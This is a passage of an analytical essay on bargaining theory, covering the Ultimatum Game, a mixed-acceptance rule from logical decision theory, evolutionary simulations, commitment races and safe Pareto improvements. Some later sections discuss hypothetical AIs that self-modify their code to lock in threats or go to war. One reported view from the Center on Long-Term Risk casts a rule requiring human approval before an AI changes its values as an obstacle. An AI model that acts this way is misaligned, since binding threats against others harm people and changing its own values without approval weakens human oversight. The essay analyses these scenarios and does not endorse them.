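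Predictors also don't need to run anyone's algorithm. In another of MacAskill's examples, a predictor guesses how people will act in Newcomb's problem from whether they are Scottish or English. A Proposer might judge in the same way whether a Responder is likely to reject $1. On the most natural reading, functional decision theory treats the link between such a trait and the Responder's choice as a mere correlation, so the Responder should take the dollar. But many ordinary predictions of human behaviour work this way, and if LDT doesn't apply to them, its case for rejecting low offers covers far fewer bargains.

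Kocurek, who supports CDT, offers a partial defence in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents*. He argues that impossible suppositions arise only for an agent that is certain which function describes its own decisions, and most people are not. A human Responder can suppose that her way of deciding, whatever it is, leads her to reject $1. That supposition is possible even if it is false, because she could have been a person who decides differently. Schwarz had suggested a similar reformulation.

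An artificial agent that can read its own source code can't avoid the problem so easily. For such agents, Kocurek points to existing accounts of impossible suppositions and argues that Schwarz's worry about coherence confuses two meanings of "not". An agent supposing a contradiction may use the word in a way that its own reasoning allows, while the theorist describing the agent's probabilities uses it in the classical way. The probabilities can then still obey the usual rules. But Kocurek leaves open which account is best and doesn't offer a complete method for deciding what would result from a given impossible supposition.

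His defence makes it easier to say what a human Responder is supposing, but it doesn't answer MacAskill's question about when a Proposer's prediction depends on the Responder's algorithm. Any derivation of the mixed-acceptance rule needs an answer to that question.

### Formal work in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has strengthened the foundations but has not solved the bargaining problem. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) rederives cooperation between FairBots using Löb's theorem. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) specify a concrete system in which programs with limited resources can prove things about each other. They check their results with the proof assistant Lean. The FairBot derivation and Duclaux and colleagues' main example both concern the Prisoner's Dilemma, where mutual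 cooperation is the obvious target and the players have no sum to divide.

In the Ultimatum Game, a proof-based Responder can get $9 from a Proposer who simulates it and adapts. Tennenholtz's theorem implies that every split from $1 to $9 is a program equilibrium, and Garrabrant's theorem guarantees a mutually acceptable outcome if the players have suitable ideas of fairness. None of these results shows that two LDT agents who care only about money would settle on $5 each, or that the Responder would accept lower offers with the probabilities given by Yudkowsky's formula.

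## Is mixed acceptance a stable equilibrium?

The mixed-acceptance rule and an offer of $5 form a Nash equilibrium. Against this rule, the Proposer gets $5 by offering an even split, slightly less on average by offering any less, and less by offering more. The Responder gets $5 and couldn't get more by changing its replies to other offers, because the Proposer never makes them.

Being a Nash equilibrium is only weak support for mixed acceptance, because the game has so many Nash equilibria. The rule supports an equilibrium at every other fair point in the same way. Gale and colleagues count 40 equilibria in a version where the players divide 40 units and each uses a fixed offer or threshold. Randomising adds infinitely many more, since any acceptance probabilities within the limit support the same split. The threshold rule is at one extreme of this range, while mixed acceptance with an exponent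 of 1.01 is almost at the other, and most of its difficulties come from being so close to the limit.

### Subgame perfection

Once the Proposer has offered $4, the Responder gets $4 by accepting for certain but only $3.33 on average by following the mixed acceptance rule. The rule also does worse than accepting after every other positive offer below $5, so it is not part of a subgame-perfect equilibrium. The threshold rule isn't either, and it does even worse after a $4 offer because it rejects the offer and leaves the Responder with nothing.

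Defenders of LDT usually reply that a policy of always accepting $4 would bring more $4 offers. Sometimes rejecting $4 costs the responder an average of 67 cents per such offer, but it is why the responder usually gets $5.

This reply presupposes a Proposer who predicts the policy, believes that the Responder will follow it, and can't foresee the draw.

The $4 offer is evidence against the assumption that the Proposer predicted the rule and wanted only money, since a Proposer like that would have offered $5. She may have predicted badly, made a slip, or never thought about the Responder's policy. An updateless agent doesn't revise its policy on seeing the offer, but it should have allowed for Proposers who do these things when it chose the policy. If most low offers come from Proposers who would make them whatever the Responder's policy, the best policy accepts low offers more often.

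### Mistaken offers

Suppose that a share m of Proposers offer $4 by accident, whatever the Responder's policy. The rest offer $5, except that each has a probability w of noticing when a Responder would always accept less, and then offers less. Compare the rule with a more lenient policy that always accepts $4 and treats lower offers as the rule does. The lenient policy earns an extra 67 cents from each accident but loses $1 whenever a Proposer notices it. The rule earns more when

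w(1 − m) > 0.67m

If 10% of offers are accidents, w must be above about 7.5%. A Responder with a $5 threshold loses $4 on each accident, so that policy beats the lenient one only if w is above 44%. Mistakes therefore favour mixed acceptance over the threshold rule. But if no Proposer notices the Responder's policy, each rejection loses money with no gain in return, so the Responder should accept everything.

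### Learning from many games

Most people would reach an equilibrium by trial and error, if at all. Gale and colleagues modelled this with large populations in which strategies spread when they earn more than average. Each Proposer has a fixed offer and each Responder a fixed threshold, and a small share of each population misreads the game and picks a strategy at random. When 1% of Proposers and 10% of Responders misread it, Proposers settled on offering 9 units out of 40, or $2.25 out of $10. With these rates swapped, the offer fell to 2 units, or 50 cents.

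A Responder who would refuse a low offer loses nothing by it until one arrives. If nearly all Proposers offer more, refusers face little selection pressure, and random mistakes can keep enough of them in the population to make low offers unprofitable. Gale and colleagues expect Responders to make more mistakes than Proposers because they have less at stake. When their model made mistakes rarer as the stakes rose, Proposers settled on 9 units under all 16 settings in their table. They warn against relying on that figure because it depends on how people make mistakes. They also expect that, over a very long time, random shocks would bring the population to the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

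Their analysis of the Ultimatum Minigame can be compared more closely with mixed acceptance. The Proposer keeps $2 if she makes the high offer and $3 if the Responder accepts the low one, so the rule would accept the low offer just under two-thirds of the time, or 66% with an exponent of 1.01. When mistakes are rare, a population that makes high offers is stable only if Responders err more than about 5.8 times as often as Proposers. In that stable population, between 50% and 59% of Responders would accept the low offer. The rule's 66% is too high, and the exponent would have to be between about 1.3 and 1.7 to bring it into that range.

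This range depends on the payoffs and on the assumption that confused Responders are equally likely to accept or reject. If a successful low offer paid the Proposer $5 instead of $3, and half of Responders accepted it, low offers would earn $2.50 on average. Proposers would then prefer them to high offers, which earn $2, and the population would move to the subgame-perfect equilibrium.

Arioli, Lucchetti and Valente (2024), in *Changing behaviour under unfairness*, study a similar model without mistakes and let the size of the unfair offer vary. If the fair offer is a share a of the sum and the unfair offer a smaller share b, unfair offers become profitable once the proportion of Responders who would accept them exceeds

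(1 − a)/(1 − b)

When the fair offer is $5 out of $10 and the unfair offer is $4, both earn Proposers the same on average if 5/6 of Responders accept unfair offers. This is also the limit on the acceptance probability in the mixed-acceptance rule. The population provably ends in one of two states. Either all Proposers are fair and some Responders would still reject an unfair offer, or all Proposers are unfair and all Responders accept. The starting proportions determine which, because each unfair offer rewards the Responders who accept it and so increases their number.

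Solving these equations shows that with an exponent of 1.01, under which 83.2% of Responders would accept $4, the population stays fair only if fewer than about one Proposer in 80,000 starts out offering $4. If more do, the share of accepters passes 5/6 before the unfair Proposers disappear. With an exponent of 2, 69% would accept, and the population can recover from a start with about 7% unfair Proposers. If half would accept, it can recover from about 30%.

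These percentages describe populations in which each Responder either always accepts or always rejects $4. Natural selection may treat individuals who randomise differently.

### Evolution with information about past deals

In the models described so far, a Responder never gains by rejecting. Nowak and colleagues added information that makes rejection profitable. They simulated 100 players, each of whom played about 50 rounds in each role per generation. Players who earned more had more offspring. A fraction of the population heard about each accepted deal. A Proposer offered the smaller of her usual amount and the lowest amount she knew the Responder had accepted. Occasionally she offered slightly less to see whether the Responder would accept it.

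When nobody heard about earlier deals, offers and minimum demands fell close to zero. As the fraction who heard about them grew, both rose to nearly half the sum.

However, the simulation doesn't show that evolution selects an even split. Nowak and colleagues assumed that no player demands more as Responder than she keeps as Proposer. They note that without this assumption, Proposers who knew the Responders' minimums perfectly would end up offering almost everything.

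The information in this model would also help a threshold Responder more than one who uses mixed acceptance, because Proposers hear which offers a Responder has accepted but not which it has refused. A mixed-acceptance Responder who takes one mistaken $4 offer would look like someone who always takes $4, and would receive more such offers.

Reputation alone can hardly enforce an exponent of 1.01. Even if Proposers also heard about refusals, they would need a long record to tell whether a Responder follows the rule. A Responder who does has a 16% chance of accepting ten $4 offers in a row, and that chance falls to 1% only after 25 offers. Accepting 85% of the time instead of 83% would make $4 offers profitable, and detecting that difference reliably would take well over a thousand replies.

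In *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game* (2013), Rand, Tarnita and colleagues obtained generous offers and high demands without any information about individuals. They simulated 100 players, each of whom played every other player in both roles. Chance played a large part in who reproduced, and mutants received random strategies. Over a range of settings, the average offer was 30–50% of the sum and the average minimum demand was 25–40%.

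Rejection can hurt a rival more than it hurts the person who rejects. Suppose Ann and Ben play for $10, each proposing once. Ann offers $4 and demands at least $4, while Ben offers $3 and demands at least $3. When Ann proposes, she keeps $6 and Ben gets $4. When Ben proposes, Ann rejects his $3, which loses her $3 and him $7, so she finishes $2 ahead. When selection is weak and mutations are so rare that at most two strategies exist at once, the most common strategy is to offer and demand a third of the sum.

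Rand and colleagues tested the model by having 140 people play the Ultimatum Game online for 40 cents. People who said it was harder in their daily lives to tell who was successful made higher offers and demands, as the model predicts. This is only a correlation with questionnaire answers, so other differences between participants may explain it.

Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that the way mutations work produces much of the fairness in the models of both Gale and Rand. A strategy drawn at random from the whole range offers and demands half the sum on average, so new mutants keep raising the average offers and demands in a selfish population. When Akdeniz and van Veelen replaced these mutations in Rand and colleagues' model with small changes of up to a tenth of the sum in either direction, both averages fell. Weakening selection could raise them again, which is unsurprising because a population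 under no selection would average half.

Akdeniz and van Veelen also compared the models with experiments. If rejection never has a benefit, low minimum demands should be more common than high ones. In the experiments they pooled, more people demanded at least some amount between a quarter and a half of the sum than demanded a minimum below a quarter. They conclude that rejection must have some benefit in a successful model, as it does in Nowak and colleagues' model.

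More recent work suggests that population structure matters too. Schank and Miller (2026), in a paper also called *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, simulated agents who live in groups, gather resources to reproduce, and have to wait between births. Generous offers, well above what Responders would have accepted, evolved reliably only when the model included both groups and waiting times. They argue that weak selection and frequent mutation can't explain all the patterns in human behaviour.

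The simulations by Gale, Nowak, Rand and their colleagues all give each Responder a fixed acceptance threshold. They help to show when refusing low offers is advantageous, but not whether individuals who randomise would do better than those who don't.

### Responders who accept everything

When every Proposer offers $5, an always-accepter earns as much as a Responder who follows the rule, so always-accepters can become more common by chance. If Proposers sometimes offer $4 by mistake, always-accepters earn more than Responders who follow the rule.

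Suppose that a share d of Responders accept everything and the Proposer can't tell who they are. If the others accept with probability p, her average take is

s · (d + (1 − d)p)

With an exponent of 1.01, a $4 offer becomes profitable once d exceeds about 0.9%. The other Responders can remove this profit by keeping the Proposer's average at $5 or below:

p ≤ (5/s − d)/(1 − d)

The table shows the highest acceptance probabilities that this allows.

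| Offer | No always-accepters | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 83% | 81% | 78% | 67% |
| $3 | 71% | 68% | 62% | 43% |
| $2 | 63% | 58% | 50% | 25% |
| $1 | 56% | 51% | 41% | 11% |

When 10% of Responders accept everything, the extra rejections cost little. A Responder using the stricter rule averages $3.26 from a mistaken $4 offer instead of $3.33, and the two players' combined loss grows by 19 cents. If Proposers make this mistake in one game out of 20, the Responder loses less than half a cent per game on average. When half of Responders accept everything, a Responder using the stricter rule averages only $2.67 from a $4 offer.

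If more than 5/9 of Responders (about 56%) always accept, the Proposer earns more on average by offering $1 than by offering $5, even if all the other Responders reject $1. The others can still hold out for less than $5. With 60% always-accepters, a $1 offer earns the Proposer at least $5.40 on average, so she would offer at most $4.60 to get everyone to accept.

As always-accepters spread, the Responders who follow the rule have to reject low offers more often, and only they lose money from the extra rejections. This makes following the rule even less attractive. After a mistaken $4 offer, an always-accepter's advantage is 67 cents when always-accepters are very rare, 74 cents when they make up 10% of Responders, and $1.33 when they make up half.

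A little information about individuals can stop this. Suppose that 5% of Proposers offer $4 by mistake, 10% of Responders accept everything, and any other Proposer who recognises an always-accepter offers it $1. Compared with other Responders, an always-accepter gains about 3.7 cents per game from mistaken offers but loses $4 each time a Proposer exploits it, so a 1% chance of recognition cancels its advantage. For Responders who always accept $4 but reject lower offers as often as the others, the chance would have to be about 4%, because a Proposer who recognises one takes only an extra dollar.

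LDT offers another reason to follow the rule when Proposers know only how Responders behave on average. If many Responders run the same algorithm, each should treat its choice of policy as the choice they all make. Accepting everything would then lower the offers to all of them. But this argument doesn't change the behaviour of Responders who use a different algorithm, and they can still profit from the others' refusals.

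### When the Proposer can try again

The rule also assumes that rejection ends the game. In the earlier example, a Proposer who offered $1, and then $5 if that was rejected, averaged about $7. If she can offer $1 twice before offering $5, she averages about $8.20.

Using a single random draw for the whole negotiation doesn't help if the Responder keeps considering unfair offers. The Proposer could start at $1 and add a dollar after each rejection until the Responder accepts, which would earn the Proposer about $7.70 on average.

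A better solution takes account of what she can expect after a rejection. If that is worth V dollars to her on average, a low offer brings her no gain when

s · p + V(1 − p) ≤ 5, which means p ≤ (5 − V)/(s − V)

Suppose the Proposer gets another chance with probability r and would then offer $5, which the Responder would accept. V is then 5r, and the limits are as follows.

| Chance of another offer | Accept $4 at most | Accept $1 at most |
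|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 56% |
| 10% | 82% | 53% |
| 50% | 71% | 38% |
| 90% | 33% | 11% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

If another offer is certain, the Responder should reject every low opening offer and accept $5 when it comes. These rejections lose no money, because the players still reach a deal. This supports the suggestion to randomise only on a final offer.

The Responder can't easily tell which offer is final. If the Responder believes her, a Proposer gains by saying that her $1 offer is final, since she can still offer $5 after a rejection. The Responder could remove this incentive by refusing all further offers after its first rejection, but then it would also lose deals with people who raise their offer to $5 for honest reasons. It is also harder to believe that a Responder would refuse a fair $5 than that it would occasionally refuse $4.

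### When the Responder cannot see the offer clearly

If everyone knows the rule and makes no mistakes, nobody rejects anything. *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* (Wolitzky, 2023) describes an ordinary equilibrium in which some rejection is unavoidable. One player demands an amount from a sum, and the other sees only a noisy signal of the demand before deciding whether to accept. The demand can exceed the whole sum, in which case accepting would leave the other player with a loss. For example, a factory chooses how much to pollute, and a regulator who can't measure the pollution exactly decides whether to shut it down.

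In every equilibrium except those in which the Responder rejects everything, the Proposer always demands exactly the whole sum. The Responder gets nothing whether he accepts or rejects, so he is willing to do either. He can't always accept, because she would then demand even more. In the equilibrium with the fewest rejections, he accepts whenever the signal is below a cutoff. At that cutoff, if the Proposer asked for slightly more, she would lose as much from extra rejections as she would gain from the larger demand.

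Suppose the sum is $10 and the signal equals the demand plus a normally distributed error. Wolitzky's formula implies that the Responder rejects about 4.5% of the time if the error has a standard deviation of $1, and about 0.3% of the time if it is 10 cents. As the signal becomes more accurate, the rejection rate approaches zero and the outcome approaches the subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which the Proposer keeps everything.

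In this equilibrium, as under mixed acceptance, the risk of rejection stops the Proposer from asking for more. But Wolitzky's Responder gives up nothing by rejecting, so he doesn't need an updateless policy or a Proposer who predicts him. He also earns nothing, whereas a Responder who follows the mixed-acceptance rule can get $5, but only if he is prepared to refuse money.

Noise also makes the mixed-acceptance rule less effective. Suppose the Responder applies the rule to a noisy estimate of the offer, with a standard deviation of 50 cents. An even split then looks unfair half the time, so the Proposer averages only $4.82 from offering $5. She averages about $5.02 from offering $4, so she prefers the unfair offer. If the Responder squares its acceptance probabilities, her best offer is within ten cents of $5.

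Wolitzky finds that when the same two players bargain repeatedly, the Responder can get a positive share if both players see the signal. He must reject whenever the signal is above the cutoff, and if he accepts instead, the players may fall into permanent conflict. If only the Responder sees the signal, the Proposer can't tell whether he followed this policy, and Wolitzky shows that a large class of strategies can't deter her from demanding everything. Private random draws cause a similar problem for mixed acceptance, because a Proposer who sees a Responder accept $4 can't tell whether it followed the draw or ignored it.

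## Does the rule hold against a player who commits to a demand first?

The mixed-acceptance rule deters a Proposer who learns about it before she chooses her offer. But she could irrevocably commit to an offer first and leave the Responder to adapt. The Responder could do the same with its threshold. If each expects the other to adapt, both have a reason to commit first.

In *The Commitment Races problem* (2019), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo considers agents who choose entirely by the expected consequences of their acts, and so ignore how their present options came about. He calls them bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in without retaliating, and cowards, because they usually give in to credible threats themselves. When two of them play Chicken, the first to throw out her steering wheel wins, since the other driver then does best to swerve, but they crash if both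 throw out their wheels at once.

Which player goes "first" depends on how much each knows about the other when it commits, not on clock time. If one player commits on Monday and the other commits on Tuesday without having heard about it, the Monday commitment has no more influence on the Tuesday player than if that player had gone first.

Suppose two players are about to divide $10, and each can either commit to demanding $8 or stay flexible. If both stay flexible, they get $5 each. If only one commits, the flexible player accepts the remaining $2. If both commit, neither gets anything. The table shows one player's payoffs.

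| | Other player stays flexible | Other player fixes a demand |
|---|---|---|
| Fix a demand for $8 | $8 | $0 |
| Stay flexible | $5 | $2 |

If q is the probability that the other player stays flexible, fixing a demand earns more on average when

8q > 5q + 2(1 − q), which means q > 40%

Two players who each put q at 50% will both fix their demands and get nothing, though neither has miscalculated. Each estimated that fixing a demand was worth $4 and staying flexible was worth $3.50.

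They could avoid this by learning more before they commit. Kokotajlo argues that players as a group gain from learning first, but each gains from committing earlier, so they may commit before they have thought enough. In his example, two AIs resolve to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand above the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. They meet years later and go to war. With the risk-averse Responder discussed earlier, the same disagreement costs the two players only 73 cents on average under the mixed-acceptance rule, whereas an outright refusal would cost them the whole $10.

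Kokotajlo argues that an AI could make lifelong commitments at will by altering its code. People can't do this, so the fact that they seldom ruin themselves to carry out threats may not show that such disasters would be rare among AIs. He thinks the stakes justify more work on the problem, though he doesn't claim that disaster is the likely outcome.

### What a fixed demand earns

Now suppose only the Proposer can commit, and she considers locking in $8 for herself. If more than 62.5% of Responders give in, she averages more than the $5 she would get from a fair offer. But if she knows the Responder uses the mixed-acceptance rule, she would average only about $4.98, so she has no reason to lock in.

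If she isn't sure that the Responder follows the rule, it deters her much less than a threshold does, as with the $1 offer earlier. The table shows how many Responders must give in for the $8 demand to be profitable, depending on what the others do.

| What the other Responders do | Share who must give in | Proposer's average from the others | Their own average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everything below $5 | 62.5% | $0.00 | $0.00 |
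| Mixed acceptance, exponent 2 | 38.5% | $3.13 | $0.78 |
| Mixed acceptance, exponent 1.01 | 0.8% | $4.98 | $1.24 |

With an exponent of 1.01, a Proposer who wrongly expects a Responder to give in loses about two cents compared with a fair offer, while the Responder loses $3.76.

### DiGiovanni's case against the fair policy

Anthony DiGiovanni, who co-wrote the paper with the meeting example, argued in August 2023 that rules of this kind don't solve the bargaining problem. He criticizes what he calls the Fair Policy, which is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. He grants, for the sake of argument, that everyone who wants a fair split has the same split in mind.

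1. The Fair Policy deters only players whose own choices depend on it.
2. A player who follows it does not let its own demand depend on what the other player demands, because others could then exploit it.
3. The other player has the same reason not to let her demand depend on the policy she faces.
4. She may therefore fix a high demand in the hope that others will comply, and the Fair Policy will not have deterred her.
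5. The policy would still work if nearly everyone adopted it independently, but there is no good reason to expect that.

A defender of LDT is most likely to dispute the fifth step, arguing that if all capable agents reason the same way, each can treat its choice of a fair policy as the choice they all make. DiGiovanni replies that agents can share a decision theory without sharing a decision procedure, the whole process that leads from their evidence to a choice. Two agents may both try to follow LDT but describe the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other, or take different shortcuts in calculating. One agent's choice is then weak evidence of the other's.

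The agents also have no obvious best procedure to converge on. Unlike a method for factoring numbers, a bargaining method works well or badly depending on the opponents, and different agents will have met, or will expect to meet, different opponents. They may also have to bargain long before they are as capable as they could become.

DiGiovanni still expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones, because they are less risky and a wider range of players accept them. He objects to the claim that a player can guarantee a good result by choosing the right policy. The third step of the argument supports that objection even if only some Proposers reason this way.

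He raises a related problem for Yudkowsky's 2013 proposal, in which each player lists worse and worse outcomes until the two lists meet. Suppose one AI, Friendly, shares human values and another, Clippy, doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down rather than fight. If Clippy agrees to use the lists, Friendly no longer has to fear a fight and may demand more, so Clippy refuses. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand if Clippy joins, but Clippy would have to verify what Friendly would have demanded otherwise.

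### Why a bargainer may refuse to look

*Taboo “equilibrium”* (DiGiovanni, 2026) explains step by step why a bargainer might refuse to read the other's program before committing, even though refusing seems foolish. In its example, two AIs, Alice and Bob, each choose a program to bargain for them. Alice's program is on a trusted server, where Bob can read it before he chooses his own.

Bob could read Alice's program to make sure that their demands don't clash. But her program may be able to detect whether he looked. If he did, he probably wanted to adapt to her demands, so she gains by adding a clause that demands more from him in that case, and Bob can foresee this.

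Suppose Bob thinks there is a probability r that the proposer's program asks for $8 if he looks and $6 if he doesn't, and that otherwise it asks for $8 either way. If he looks, he will accept $2. If he commits to demanding $4 without looking, he gets $4 with probability r and nothing otherwise. If he cares only about his average payoff, he should refuse to look when r is above 50%.

Bob could choose a program without looking, but have it lower its demand whenever the two demands would clash. Alice then gains by including a clause in her program that demands more from programs that back down, so Bob may prefer a program that doesn't back down. Finally, Bob might hope that he and Alice reason so similarly that they will choose compatible demands anyway. DiGiovanni notes a further difficulty with this, which is that even identical reasoners may have different evidence when they choose.

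A mixed-acceptance program is a partial exception to the argument about backing down. It sometimes accepts high demands, but too rarely for Alice to gain by raising hers. A clause demanding more from such a program would slightly reduce her average payoff. The remaining danger is that she fixed a high demand without expecting to meet such a program.

An earlier essay by DiGiovanni, *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (2026), describes another reason to avoid information. Alice may plan to use a sophisticated program but be unable, for now, to prove that she will follow it. Meanwhile, Bob could lock in a high demand, which makes sense for him only if she will find out and adapt. So she blocks herself from learning about his commitments and tries to show him that she has done so. This is risky, because Bob may do the same.

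DiGiovanni concludes that theorists shouldn't assume such players will reach a Nash equilibrium. In one equilibrium of the game with $8 demands, each player fixes a demand 60% of the time, so their demands clash in 36% of games and each player averages $3.20. But reaching it requires each player to estimate the other's behaviour correctly, and a player who studies the other closely enough to do so may get a worse deal. Past behaviour may also be a poor guide if it comes from bargains with much lower stakes. DiGiovanni adds that clashes still aren't inevitable.

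### Rocks, boulders and delegates

Samin replies to the problem of commitment races that a player should respond to a demand the same way however it came about. If the Proposer has committed to offering $4, the Responder still accepts with a probability just below 5/6. Samin compares a committed player to a stone with a threat written on it, and a commenter imagined a rock with a demand for "$9" painted on it. A Responder who makes the best reply to the rock takes $1 and leaves it with $9. Under the mixed-acceptance rule, the rock averages $4.97, three cents less than a fair split, so a player who knows the Responder follows this rule gains nothing by committing to the same demand.

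In an exchange with Samin, DiGiovanni objected that the other player may have committed while expecting a different policy. Locking in a demand for $9 is a mistake for a Proposer who knows about the rule but may be a reasonable gamble for one who doesn't, so Samin is right about the first case and DiGiovanni about the second. Another commenter argued that the side making a threat and the side resisting it face much the same choice, since each wants the other to adapt. Resisters may have an advantage, such as an ability to cooperate with one another, but other asymmetries could favour those who make threats.

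Samin's advice also needs an exception for nature. Dai pointed out that a driver will swerve to avoid a boulder rolling towards the car, or an animal too simple to predict anyone's policy. If LDT agents give way to nature, other agents have a reason to look like part of it.

Samin's answer depends on why the boulder is there. If someone rolled it because drivers tend to swerve, it is a threat, and a driver who always swerves will meet more of them. If it came loose in the rain, no policy could have prevented it, and the driver should swerve. The same test explains why an LDT tenant pays rent. The landlord would evict a non-paying tenant to let the flat to someone who pays, so eviction is in the landlord's interest whether or not it frightens anyone. By contrast, a Proposer makes a threat if she rewrites her own preferences so that she no longer wants anything less than $8, even if she is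 now sincere. The test uses the facts about the past that Kokotajlo's bullies and cowards ignore.

In practice, the Responder may not know where an offer came from. Suppose that a machine offers $1 in a fraction n of games, whatever the Responder's policy. In the rest, a Proposer can disguise herself as the machine, and will do so if it earns her more than offering $5. A Responder who accepts everything always gets $1. One who applies the mixed-acceptance rule to every $1 offer averages

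0.55n + 5(1 − n)

which is more than $1 unless n is above about 90%. Disguise is therefore not much of a problem for the rule in the Ultimatum Game.

The problem is serious in Chicken, where refusing to give way can be disastrous. In the earlier version, a coin toss is worth 2 to each driver. A driver who swerves alone loses 1, one who goes straight while the other swerves gains 5, and both lose 100 in a crash. But a rival who rolls a boulder down the road instead of driving loses nothing in a crash. To keep her from averaging more than 2, the driver can swerve no more than 40% of the time. A driver who follows that policy when the boulder is natural loses 60.4 on average. If natural boulders make up more than about 5% of encounters and the driver can't recognise them, the driver does better to swerve every time, even if rivals then send boulders whenever they can.

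People already use something like the painted rock when they send a delegate who has no authority to negotiate. A commenter on Samin's post gave the example of customer service workers whose job is to send complainants away empty-handed and never refer them to a superior. Suppose a firm tells a clerk to offer customers exactly $2 out of a disputed $10. The clerk can't change the offer, whatever the customer's policy is. By Samin's test, the customer should consider why the firm chose those instructions, which is that it expected customers to accept. If all customers used the mixed-acceptance rule, the firm would average $4.98 from this offer, and would do slightly better by letting the clerk offer $5.

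If the firm knew only how customers in general behave, one customer's policy would have made no difference to the instructions. Under LDT's formula, that customer would treat the offer as fixed and take the $2. Samin holds that it doesn't matter whether the sender had LDT agents in mind. This is reasonable if many customers run the same algorithm, because their shared policy could have changed the firm's expectations, but it is hard to justify for a customer who reasons unlike everyone else.

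### What updatelessness adds

Some people expect updateless agents to avoid commitment races, because these agents can learn whatever they like and still do what they would have wanted to commit to beforehand. Yudkowsky made this point in reply to Soto, who had described updateless agents as afraid to learn more. Yudkowsky made an exception for encounters with an agent that punishes others merely for having learned something, at a cost to itself. Alice's clause against looking resembles that kind of punishment. If she knows that Bob will follow the same policy whether or not he looks, the clause gains her nothing, and she may lose a deal by demanding more.

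Soto agreed that updateless agents can learn freely, but said the hard part is choosing which information their acts should depend on. If an agent's demand depends on the other player's, the agent can avoid a clash, but the other player can exploit this. If its demand doesn't depend on the other player's, the agent keeps its influence but risks a clash. Which is better depends on the agent's beliefs when it chooses its policy, and no rule gives the right answer for all beliefs.

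In the game with $8 demands, an updateless agent commits to its demand if it starts out 50% confident that the other player will be flexible, but not if it starts out 30% confident. If two agents that started at 50% meet, each sticks to its demand even after learning that the other has committed too, and both get nothing. A causal agent that had not committed would back down and take $2. Causal agents can have the same problem, since they can also commit, but updatelessness doesn't remove it.

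DiGiovanni accepts that some forms of updatelessness could help an agent that fixed its demand only because it hadn't thought of another fair way to divide the money. On discovering one, the agent could switch to the policy it would have chosen had it known about that division from the start. This might prevent Kokotajlo's war between the two AIs with different ideas of bullying, but it wouldn't help two players who understood the alternatives and each gambled on the other giving in.

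### Making clashes less costly

If players can't be sure of avoiding a clash, they may still be able to lose less when one happens. A comment on *A high-level model of AI bargaining* suggests a limited punishment for two players who each commit to taking 51%. Each destroys anything the other has above 49%, and then another half a percentage point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51%. If both end up with u per cent,

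u = 49 − 0.5(51 − u), which gives u = 47

Together they lose 6% of the total instead of all of it. But both have to punish this way, and their demands differ by only two percentage points.

Safe Pareto improvements, such as the simulated war mentioned earlier, don't require players to moderate their demands. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AIs that each lock in a demand for 60% of a resource before either can verify what the other has done. A safe Pareto improvement would change only what happens after these demands clash. In another method, an AI or its designers add a surrogate goal, which the AI cares about slightly more than its original one. The best way to threaten the AI is then to threaten the surrogate goal, and carrying out that threat doesn't damage what the AI originally valued.

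Making clashes less harmful can also tempt players to demand more. In the game with $8 demands, suppose both players get $1 after a clash instead of nothing. The table compares average payoffs when each player fixes a demand with the same probability. It also includes their average payoffs if they reach a new Nash equilibrium after taking the $1 into account.

| | Each player fixes a demand | Each player's average |
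|---|---|---|
| Nothing after a clash | 60% of the time | $3.20 |
| $1 after a clash, demands unchanged | 60% of the time | $3.56 |
| $1 after a clash, demands adjusted | 75% of the time | $2.75 |

The fallback helps if the players bargain as they would have without it, but if they take advantage of it, both end up worse off than before.

The agenda considers two conditions that could prevent this. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same amount whether or not the other player takes part in the safe Pareto improvement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the other player would not take part. An AI that demands 60% from everyone meets participation independence, but it violates foreknowledge independence if it would have demanded only 50% had it known that the other player wouldn't take part. The players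 in the last row of the table could also meet participation independence by fixing demands 75% of the time against everyone. Researchers have not settled which condition players would insist on.

Both conditions concern what an agent would have done in other circumstances, so they are hard to verify, as Friendly's promise was for Clippy. A surrogate goal may be easier to check, because others can inspect the goal itself, but it may work only if the AI adopts it before making any other bargaining commitments. Players could also start a new dispute over which safe Pareto improvement to use. The Center on Long-Term Risk expects advanced AIs to use these methods by default, but warns that earlier AIs or human developers could mistakenly prevent them from doing so. For example, if a developer forbids an AI to change its values without human approval, the AI can't adopt a surrogate goal when it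 can't reach any humans.

The mixed-acceptance rule can be adjusted for cases where the players can save some money after a rejection. Suppose that each would get $1, and that the Proposer has committed to demanding $8 for herself. Because she now loses less from a rejection, the Responder would have to lower its maximum acceptance probability from 62.5% to 57% to keep her average at or below $5. The Responder would reject more often, but at these limits its own average would rise from $1.25 to $1.57.
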